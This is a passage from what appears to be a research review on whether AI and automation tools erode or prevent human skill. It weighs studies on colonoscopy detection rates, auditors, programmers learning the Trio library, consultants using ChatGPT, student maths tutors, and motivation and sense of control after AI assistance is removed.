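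In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and it was on some days and off others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the doctors got used to the system. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

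The comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The study is easy to mistake for a randomised experiment because it took place within a randomised trial, which used dates to assign patients to examinations with or without AI once the system was in place.

The centres' workload and patients also changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The adjustment accounts for these two differences only as far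 as the recorded data allow. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. If busier doctors hurried, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

The detection rate *with* AI is another reason for doubt. It was 25.3% in the later period, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If the AI was helping and the patients were comparable, the rate should have risen. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become worse even with help, and the data don't show which.

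Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues also object that the secondary outcomes didn't clearly decline, but this is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than it seems. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% wasn't statistically significant, but it is nearly the same as the proportional drop in the detection rate (21%). The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a substantial change.

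A more basic problem is that the doctors never stopped practising. They did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues argue that an unrelated change in skill over such a short time is unlikely because the doctors were so experienced, but that experience also makes it unlikely that they forgot how to find adenomas. The researchers' own explanation is that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort or attention, which might reverse quickly if the AI were taken away.

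### What later colonoscopy studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is removed. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

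| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Three of the six experienced doctors found growths less often afterwards, and the other three more often. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland might be temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI on other days.

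The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a decline, however. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher odds. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that is a range of roughly 23% to 31%, so a drop of five percentage points would fit the data. The AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it. If they paid little attention to its marks, they had little chance to become dependent on them.

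Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them done with AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some harm from it.

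The same data led to a dispute about whether the detection rate measures the right skill. Henry and East's letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large growths and cancers in the group without AI, and suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. It argues that these numbers are small, that most of the cancers were too large for AI to matter, and that the patients probably differed in ways the study hadn't measured.

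This dispute concerns what doctors find while using AI, so it is not direct evidence of skill loss, but it reveals a weakness in all these studies. The detection rate counts an examination that finds one tiny adenoma the same as one that finds a large, dangerous growth, so a doctor could maintain the rate while getting worse at finding dangerous growths. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a short-term drop in unaided performance plausible, but they don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

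### Whether people notice their own decline

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, proposed that AI assistants could speed up experts' loss of skill without the experts noticing. Their argument is theoretical, and they observed that there was little research on how such assistants affect users' skills.

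The idea is plausible because people usually judge their ability by their results, which are partly the assistant's work when they use one. The data scientist may remember being good at finding leaks and see that her recent models have worked well, but she can't tell from either whether she could find a leak today.

The accounting case fits the hypothesis well. The team leader said that nobody had recognised the possibility of skill erosion while the program was running. But people gave these accounts after the problem had come to light, so hindsight may have shaped them. The program was also conventional software, not AI. The Polish and Norwegian studies measured how many growths doctors found, but not how many they expected to find without help, so neither tested the hypothesis's claim about awareness.

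Many professionals know about the general risk. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This is consistent with Macnamara and colleagues, because people can worry about the future and still overestimate how well they would do today without AI. But it suggests that professionals are less likely to be completely oblivious now than the accountants were.

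A fairly simple experiment could test this hypothesis directly. Researchers could ask experts who use AI to predict their score on a task without it, measure their actual score, and repeat this every few months. They would do the same with a comparison group that keeps working by hand. If the hypothesis is right, the AI group's scores should fall while its predictions stay too high. The comparison group is essential because people who have never used AI also misjudge their own skill.

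### From accountants and doctors to data scientists

The accounting case is probably the most relevant to an experienced data scientist. Both she and the accountants are responsible for technical work that software delivers finished, and both have time to look things up, unlike someone flying an aircraft or examining a bowel. Forgetting to ask whether the same patient appears in both the training and test data is worse than forgetting the name of a setting. She will know when she needs the name and can search for it, but nothing will prompt her to check for the repeated patient.

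A change of software could expose this kind of gap, as it did at the accounting firm. Suppose the hospital's old tool automatically kept all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split, and its replacement splits them at random. In the earlier example, the validation score would rise from 0.72 to 0.80, but the model would do no better on new patients. The team might conclude that the new tool was an improvement. The accountants had mismatched balance sheets and questions from the tax office to alert them. The hospital would find the error only if someone thought to compare the predictions with what happened to patients.

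Data scientists may lose less skill because many of them still write code, explore data and explain results to colleagues, which exercises some of the same knowledge. An AutoML tool's ranking can also show an attentive user which kinds of model work well, whereas users of the accounting program mostly saw only a completed form. If a tool disappears, another with similar functions is often available. The greater danger may be that the replacement differs in a small way that nobody remembers to check.

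Evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. They also cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. Calculator users still decide what to calculate, while a coding agent can take over that kind of decision too. It is not yet known whether this difference leads to more skill loss.

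There is little direct evidence about software work. Margondai and colleagues found only industry data on code and self-reports. The code data show what people produced with their tools, so they can't show what those people could have done alone. Lenharo's article also describes a randomised trial by Anthropic with 52 software engineers, but the trial measured what they learned from a new task, not whether they lost existing skills.

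A proper study would need to test experienced practitioners without their tools over several years. This would be hard because people who still work entirely by hand are becoming harder to find, and those who choose to may differ from everyone else. The work itself is also changing. If the data scientist takes twice as long as before to tune a model by hand, but has become much better at specifying what an agent should build, researchers would have to decide which ability still matters before they could say whether she had lost anything important.

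## How newcomers fail to acquire skill

Unlike the data scientist in the previous section, who had modelled by hand for ten years, the hospital analyst has never done so. An AutoML tool can't take away modelling skill they don't have, but it may keep them from gaining it. To detect this, researchers have to compare people who learned with a tool to similar people who learned without one, and test both groups without the tool. Most of the evidence comes from accounting, programming, consulting and school mathematics.

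### What a ready-made choice leaves out

An analyst who has to choose an algorithm alone must first think of candidates, which means asking what sort of problem predicting readmission is and what has worked on similar problems. A tool that displays a top-ranked model removes the need to ask. The analyst may see the other models further down the list, but they never had to work out why anyone would try those models and not others.

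The analyst also makes fewer mistakes, which helps the hospital but leaves the analyst with less to learn from. Suppose they let a decision tree grow to a depth of 30, and it predicts almost perfectly for the training patients but badly for everyone else. By reducing the depth and watching the gap in accuracy close, they learn what the setting does and how to recognise a model that has memorised its data. If a tool chooses a depth of six for them, they get a better model but miss the chance to learn this.

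*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) describes expertise as knowledge of how the parts of a problem relate to each other. Beginners tend to remember surface details instead. The analyst might conclude from the readmission project that large combinations of decision trees are best for hospital data. An expert would remember that they did well because the table had 10,000 stays, and would expect them to do worse in a study of 80 patients.

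Sometimes newcomers hardly get to do the work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites research by Beane on surgical robots, which let an expert surgeon control the whole operation from a console. Surgeons then needed less help from trainees, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, though some trainees found other ways to learn.

### The theory of technology dominance

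Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, who study accounting and information systems, published the best-known theory of this problem in 1998. Large professional firms had expected expert systems to cut labour costs and spread scarce expertise, but a decade later they had almost entirely abandoned them. Arnold and Sutton wanted to explain why, and to predict when relying on such a system would help or harm its users.

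They began with reliance, which they defined as taking a system's processes and outputs into account when forming one's own decision. It is a matter of degree, and it depends on four conditions:

- **Task experience.** Among people with little or moderate experience, those with less experience rely on the system more.
- **Task complexity.** People rely on the system more when the task is harder.
- **Familiarity.** Experienced people facing a complex task rely more on a system they know well.
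- **Cognitive fit.** Experienced people facing a complex task also rely more on a system that solves the problem in roughly the way an expert would.

A beginner therefore relies on the system almost by default, while an expert needs several reasons to. The hospital analyst would probably accept an AutoML tool's first recommendation, but the data scientist might wait until she had used the tool for a while and seen that it split the data sensibly.

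Arnold and Sutton's theory also predicts that when a system contains far more expertise than its users, those who know less are more likely to make poor decisions. A novice may enter the wrong data, and can't tell whether the answer is reasonable. The theory predicts that experts will decide better with the system than without it, provided that it works like an "electronic colleague" and they stay involved. In one test that Sutton and colleagues describe, an expert system for insolvency cases increased bias in novices' decisions but reduced it in experts'.

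Arnold and Sutton predicted that long-term use of these systems would deskill users, and that a profession that relied widely on the systems would stop advancing its own knowledge. The first prediction covers both experts who lose skill and novices who never gain it. The second is very hard to test, because nobody knows how fast the profession would have advanced without the systems.

A novice with an expert system may make worse decisions than an expert with the same system, but much better ones than a novice without it. Comparing novices only with experts can therefore mislead. For a hospital that can't hire a data scientist, the comparison with unaided novices may be the one that matters.

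### Tests on auditors

Audit firms are a good place to test the long-term prediction because they have used support systems for many years, and some systems guide users much more tightly than others. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three large international firms to list, without using their firm's system, the main business risks in an industry they knew. Auditors who normally used a system with little decision support listed more relevant risks.

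The theory predicts this result, but the researchers called their study exploratory. It covered only three firms, so a difference in recruitment, training or clients could have produced the same gap. The task also tested declarative knowledge, so it can't show whether these auditors would have overlooked the same risks in a real company's accounts.

An experiment by Seow, also described by Sutton and colleagues, suggests how a system might narrow what people look for. Participants assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. One version of the system made them mark each control on a fixed list as present or absent. The other showed a similar list but let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. People with the fixed list more often missed weaknesses that weren't on it. An analyst whose AutoML report has a box for missing values but none for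 repeated patients could easily make a similar mistake.

Seow tested people while they were using the system, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they learned. McCall and colleagues tested people later. They taught management accountants with either a computerised knowledge system that made information easy to find or printed materials that the accountants had to search. The group with the computerised system did better on projects during the course, but several weeks later, without any materials, it remembered significantly less and performed worse. This is better evidence that newcomers can fail to acquire skill, and it implies that good work during training can be a poor sign of learning.

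Interviews with auditors are less consistent. Dowling and Leech found that junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily, while their seniors doubted the juniors could manage without the system. But in a later study by Stensjö, junior auditors readily admitted that they didn't understand the automated tasks they completed. Newcomers may therefore know that they have missed something, at least when an interviewer asks. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the theory, though Sutton and Arnold are assessing a theory they proposed.

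### Fifty-two developers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the most direct experiment on a technical skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous programming lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database.

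The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that fetched records and handled any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution to both tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible.

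Then everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. It asked them to find bugs, say what pieces of code did and answer questions about concepts. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the group without it. The standardised difference was d = 0.738, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so a typical programmer from the group without AI would outscore roughly 77% of the other group. With 26 people in each group, this estimate is imprecise, and values from about 0.2 to 1.3 would fit the data. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points, which is 15% of 27, not 17%.)

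The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 programmers without it did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was faster, but mainly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main experiment.

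#### What the assistant's users missed

Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the errors were typing mistakes that taught nothing about Trio, but fixing others required understanding how it works. In asynchronous Python, calling a function is often not enough to run it, because the program must also "await" the result. A programmer who forgets this gets a warning that the function never ran and has to find out why. Programmers with AI ran into far fewer errors of this kind.

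The gap between the groups was largest on the quiz questions about debugging and smallest on those about reading code. This fits the idea that people learn to find faults by encountering them. It is also worrying because debugging is the skill a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and they didn't vary the number of errors experimentally. The programmers without AI also spent more time writing code, which could have helped them even if encountering errors did not.

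Copying out the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help. People who typed it took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz.

#### Six ways of using it

The researchers watched screen recordings of the programmers and sorted most of those with the assistant into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | How they used the assistant | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
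| Iterative debugging | 4 | Asked it again and again to check or fix their code | 24% | 31 |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 35% | 22 |
| Delegation | 4 | Had it write all the code from the start | 39% | 19.5 |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 65% | 22 |
| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 68% | 24 |
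| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 86% | 24 |

The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations improves learning. People who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better at programming, and might have scored well however they used it. Those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were already lost. The groups were also tiny, and the score of 86% comes from two people.

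Even taken at face value, the table doesn't show that the assistant improved anyone's learning. The seven people who asked only about concepts seem to have avoided the harm, but they scored 65%, about the same as the average for programmers with no assistant.

#### An hour with an old chat assistant

The experiment took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. A later quiz might have shown a smaller gap, if neither group remembered much, or a larger one, if people remember what they work out for themselves for longer. People who use a library at work come back to it many times, and might learn what they missed when something breaks. These programmers' jobs didn't depend on knowing Trio. They were paid $150 whether or not they learned it and were told to be fast, so they had a good reason to delegate.

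GPT-4o is now an old model, but it could already solve both tasks, so a better model couldn't have given these programmers much more complete answers. The difference between a chat assistant and a coding agent matters more than the model's age. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because users have even less to do, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. An agent could also change which skills are worth having. If it reliably writes correct Trio code, a programmer may need to know when to use the library and how to recognise a faulty program, but not much about the library's functions.

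Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. The sponsor's interests are a smaller concern than usual, though, because the company sells coding assistants and published a result that is awkward for that business.

### Consultants doing data science

Learning a library is quite different from choosing a model. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, came closer to the hospital analyst's situation by giving data science tasks to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom could barely code. They randomly gave half of nearly 1,000 consultants access to ChatGPT with GPT-4 and trained them to use it. The other half were trained to use web search and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The main analysis covers the 487 who completed the experiment.

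Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if left to itself:

- **Coding:** clean and combine two tables in Python and find the five customers with the highest average cost.
- **Statistics:** find the mistakes in an AI's plan for predicting who will take out a mortgage, interpret plots and calculate probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past football results to build a model of how predictable each match was.

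The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. On coding, they scored 14 points below BCG's own data scientists, who worked without AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 points below the data scientists. On prediction, even the consultants with ChatGPT did clearly worse than the data scientists.

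Afterwards, everyone answered five short questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as filtering rows in Python, handling missing categories, and the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. Consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others, despite having just done much better work on related tasks. They also did no worse, so the result isn't evidence that ChatGPT harmed their learning. Both groups may have learned nothing, or both may have learned a little in different ways. Five questions are also too few to detect a modest difference in skill.

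The prediction task required a written description of the method, but consultants with ChatGPT could use it to write the description. The researchers didn't ask them to explain their work afterwards, so it is unknown how many could have told a client why their model was reasonable. BCG's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, warns that employees may lack the knowledge to check such work and may not notice when the tool is wrong.

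The trial also found that using ChatGPT made people worse at judging its limits. On four problems that it couldn't solve, consultants who had used it rated its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who hadn't. An hour or two of successful use apparently made them trust the tool more without showing them where it failed.

Unlike the programmers, the consultants didn't fall behind a comparison group, perhaps because the people without AI differed in how well they could learn from their mistakes. Experienced Python programmers could usually find and fix their errors in Trio, but many consultants without ChatGPT knew too little to get useful feedback from theirs. Difficulty probably helps people learn only if they have some chance of overcoming it, so using a tool may reduce learning less for a complete beginner than for someone who is nearly ready to do the work alone.

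### Programmers over several years

Hour-long experiments can't show whether such gaps persist. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or of a similar contest for school pupils. ICPC teams compete in person under supervision and can't use AI.

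The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from three features of a person's practice: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Submitting AI-written solutions could produce this pattern. Among users Yao couldn't link to either contest, those with a stronger pattern gained less in their Codeforces rating after ChatGPT's release. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain of 300. This association was strongest among people who started competing after the first widely used coding assistant came out.

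Among users who had reached the supervised contests, the link was weak and not statistically significant. In the ICPC finals, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with slightly better results for contestants who had started in the AI era. A shift of one standard deviation corresponded to about 0.12 more problems solved by the contestant's team, compared with an average of 4.8. This result is based on only 67 contestants and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

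Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising and others use it to practise better, and that the qualifying rounds remove the first group. In Yao's model, unaided skill z depends on effort e and AI use a:

$$z = L(e, a), \qquad L(0, a) = 0$$

In the second equation, AI use without effort produces no skill. The model also assumes that AI makes a given amount of effort more productive. Both assumptions depend on what counts as effort. A learner who carefully studies an AI's solution is making an effort, even if they wrote none of it.

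The study's long time span is valuable, but the evidence that AI caused the differences is weak. The practice pattern didn't change suddenly when ChatGPT came out. People who started shortly before the first coding assistants practised in much the same way as later entrants at the same stage of their careers. After allowing for career stage, there was also no difference between the earliest and latest entrants on the easiest problems, where AI should have been most useful. Yao acknowledges all this and treats the pattern as a rough sign of AI-style practice. The Codeforces rating isn't a clean measure of unaided skill, because its contests are unsupervised. Only the two supervised contests test people without AI. For people who started in the AI era, the ICPC results are mild evidence against the skill non-formation hypothesis. Results from the contest for school pupils are in the same direction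 but too imprecise to add much (p = 0.31).

### Tools that left learning intact

The clearest evidence that a tool's design matters comes from a school experiment. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of a GPT-4 chatbot in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a chatbot tutor that gave hints but not answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

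| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more correct | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more correct | About the same |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better in practice but learned less, as McCall's accountants had with the searchable system. The researchers concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor avoided nearly all of this harm. Because the researchers compared two versions of the same technology, they could be much more confident than Shen and Tamkin that the kind of help made the difference.

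But the tutor didn't improve test results, even though students who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the tutor was very successful. A hospital that judges a junior analyst by the models they produce with AutoML could make the same mistake.

Customer-service workers may have learned something lasting from an AI assistant. Yao cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on a call centre where the assistant suggested replies during customer chats. It helped new and less skilled workers most. During outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Some of this improvement could come from ordinary experience, and speed doesn't show that they solved problems better. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefits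 of AI help always disappear when the help does.

Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gain among weaker players. The player still has to choose every move, because a chess computer replaces only the opponent. In Autor and colleagues' three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had worked with AI later outperformed a comparison group on a task without it. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. The tool may therefore speed up learning for some beginners and replace it for others, which an average would hide.

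### When help replaces learning

In the harmful cases, the tool did the work that people later had to do alone. The ordinary chatbot solved the mathematics problems, and the programmers who learned least let the assistant write or repair their code. The tutor and the chess computer left that work to the learner. Call-centre workers got ready-made suggestions, but they could see how the customer responded during the conversation. This suggests that people can learn from seeing good answers if they also find out whether and why those answers work.

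Prior knowledge also seems to matter. The more experienced patent lawyers got more lasting benefit, possibly because they could tell what was new or clever in a suggestion. This is close to Arnold and Sutton's view that experts gain from systems that novices can't evaluate. But in the call centre and among the chess players, the weaker performers gained most. Both settings provide frequent and fairly clear feedback, which might make up for a lack of knowledge. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

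By this standard, an AutoML tool used in the usual way resembles an ordinary chatbot. It gives the analyst a finished model, and the analyst doesn't find out for at least a month whether the model works. Sutton and colleagues expect novices to learn more from systems designed to show how the parts of a problem relate, so an AutoML tool could in principle teach novices as well as choose models for them.

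Taking the tool away wouldn't necessarily help, though. A programmer who forgets to await a function in Trio gets a warning within seconds, but an analyst who leaves the follow-up billing code in the table gets an excellent score, even if they built the model by hand, so they learn nothing from the mistake itself.

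## How delegation affects motivation and control

An analyst needs motivation to learn from a tool's output and enough agency to use what they learn. These are separate outcomes, and people can keep one while losing the other. The hospital analyst might eagerly start a new AutoML project every month but always install the top-ranked model. The experienced data scientist might be free to overrule the tool but find supervising it dull.

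### Why interest might fade

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something because they find it interesting or enjoyable, not for a reward. According to self-determination theory, people stay interested in an activity when they feel they are choosing what they do (autonomy) and are good at it (competence).

A recommender could support or undermine the needs for autonomy and competence. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 review, concludes that workers who can decide how to use AI may reorganise their jobs around more meaningful tasks, whereas those with rigid AI workflows may simply comply. After producing a working model in an afternoon, the analyst may feel capable, or may feel that the tool did everything that took skill.

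A simpler economic explanation is that people don't learn what they don't expect to need. Suppose an analyst would take 40 hours to learn to tune decision trees well, and the skill would save ten hours on each of ten projects. The skill is worth learning if the analyst has to tune by hand, but not if a tool does the job equally well. The analyst may sensibly spend the 40 hours on something else without having lost any interest in decision trees.

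That calculation leaves out how knowledge helps the analyst check the tool. Understanding data leakage may save no time on a normal project but prevent a serious mistake on one where leakage occurs. The analyst may undervalue this benefit for the same reasons they may check too little.

The right remedy may depend on the explanation. If the analyst has lost interest, more choice over the work might help, even if the knowledge is no more useful than before. If learning isn't worth the effort, the hospital could require analysts to explain their models before installing them, which would make the knowledge useful even to someone who finds it boring.

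### Going back to work without AI

*Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies with more than 3,500 participants, who did tasks such as drafting emails and brainstorming ideas. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

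AI improved people's work on the first task. But when they moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, on average across the studies. Both stayed about the same for people who had worked alone throughout.

People's sense of control fell while they worked with AI and recovered when they went back to working alone, which is when their motivation dropped. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting, and that feeling less in charge weakens people's connection to the work. But people felt in control again when they reported being bored, so a lack of autonomy at that moment can't be the whole explanation. The second task may have seemed dull mainly by contrast with the first.

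These were small writing tasks, and the figures are self-reported. A data scientist may care more about her models than a participant cares about a practice email. The researchers also warn of disengagement and burnout over time, but these experiments can't establish either effect.

Research on students, however, often suggests that AI tools increase motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes an eight-week study in which Chinese university students became more motivated to learn a language, felt more in control and felt less anxious when they used Duolingo and related AI tools. The meta-analysis also cites research suggesting that language model support can increase programming students' motivation and competence.

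These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. The students used AI to learn something they wanted to learn, whereas the office tasks had no such purpose. Wu and colleagues also measured motivation after taking the AI away, and a person can enjoy working with a tool but afterwards enjoy working without it less than they used to.

The effect of delegation probably also depends on which parts of the work people give up. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages of a job can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may suffer more. If the same is true of modelling, the data scientist would lose more interest than the analyst, who never made those choices.

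### Giving up sooner

People can find a task boring and still finish it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured persistence more directly, in three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved a series of problems, and one group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for all but the last three. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". In the first two trials, which used fraction problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. Participants could skip any problem, and those in the fraction trials knew that their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

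The table shows the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial has the largest gap between the groups in the share of problems solved, but it is the least reliable. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. As a result, 26% of the comparison group was excluded but only 3% of the AI group. If the excluded people had been kept and had solved none of the final problems, both groups would have solved about 55% of them. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows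 that the exclusions could account for most of the gap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged this problem and fixed it in the second trial by testing everyone before the AI group got any help. They then excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant.

In the second trial, the 189 people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65% of the problems and skipping 13%. The 82 who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant, and the groups probably differed in ability or effort from the start, even though their scores on three easy problems had been similar. The 37 who said they hadn't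 used the assistant solved 89%, although they, like the comparison group, had no help from AI.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. This is questionable, because someone who has had less practice with fractions may skip a problem they can't do. The reading trial is better evidence of a change in persistence. Five practice questions are unlikely to make anyone a much better reader, yet people who had used AI skipped considerably more often. (In that trial, the researchers also counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip.)

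They offer two possible reasons. Quick answers from AI may change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels like more effort. People who rely on AI may also never find out what they can do by themselves, and so give up on problems they could have solved. A third possibility is that people were annoyed to lose a useful assistant. The comparison groups in the last two trials also lost a sidebar, but it held only old solutions or general tips, so they may have missed it less.

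If something similar happens in technical work, people may miss faults they have the skill to find. Finding out why a model's score has jumped may take hours of tedious comparison, with no guarantee of an answer, and someone who gives up after 20 minutes may leave a leak in place. But a data scientist has professional reasons to persist that these participants lacked. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may not last until the next day.

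### Feeling in control

Laboratory studies usually measure the sense of agency (the feeling of control), not agency itself. One measure relies on intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the delay between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement was voluntary than when it was involuntary.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) applied this measure to automation. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading to avoid other planes. At the lowest of four levels of automation, the participant chose the new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. The system took over one more of these steps at each level, until the participant only watched. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the command and a message showing whether it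 had worked. After each block of trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With more automation, the delays seemed longer and the ratings fell. The average correlation between the two measures within each person was −0.84, though each correlation is based on only four data points. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the result as a change in how people perceive cause and effect, not only in how much credit they give themselves.

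This experiment reveals little about actual control. Participants' control fell along with their feeling of it, so the results can't show what happens when the two differ. Berberian and colleagues left for later research the question of whether people who feel more in control also perform better. At the highest level of automation, participants had no button to press and timed the delay from a light and a sound instead, which may have affected their estimates. The delays lasted about two seconds at most, whereas an AutoML search can run for hours.

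A later experiment did separate people's sense of control from their actual control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 people to follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly corrected their errors. At 33% automation, the computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the target by a third, and people felt *more* in control than with no help. Their sense of control began to decline only when automation exceeded 90%. Ueda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which assistance increased participants' sense of control even though they knew they were being helped.

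In Berberian's experiment, participants could see that the automation had taken over some of their steps, whereas Ueda's participants kept moving the joystick and saw good results. An AutoML tool that requires many clicks and returns high scores could also make users feel in control. If so, the analyst might feel most in control when the model's high AUC of 0.98 is meaningless because it comes from the follow-up billing code.

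### What AutoML users kept for themselves

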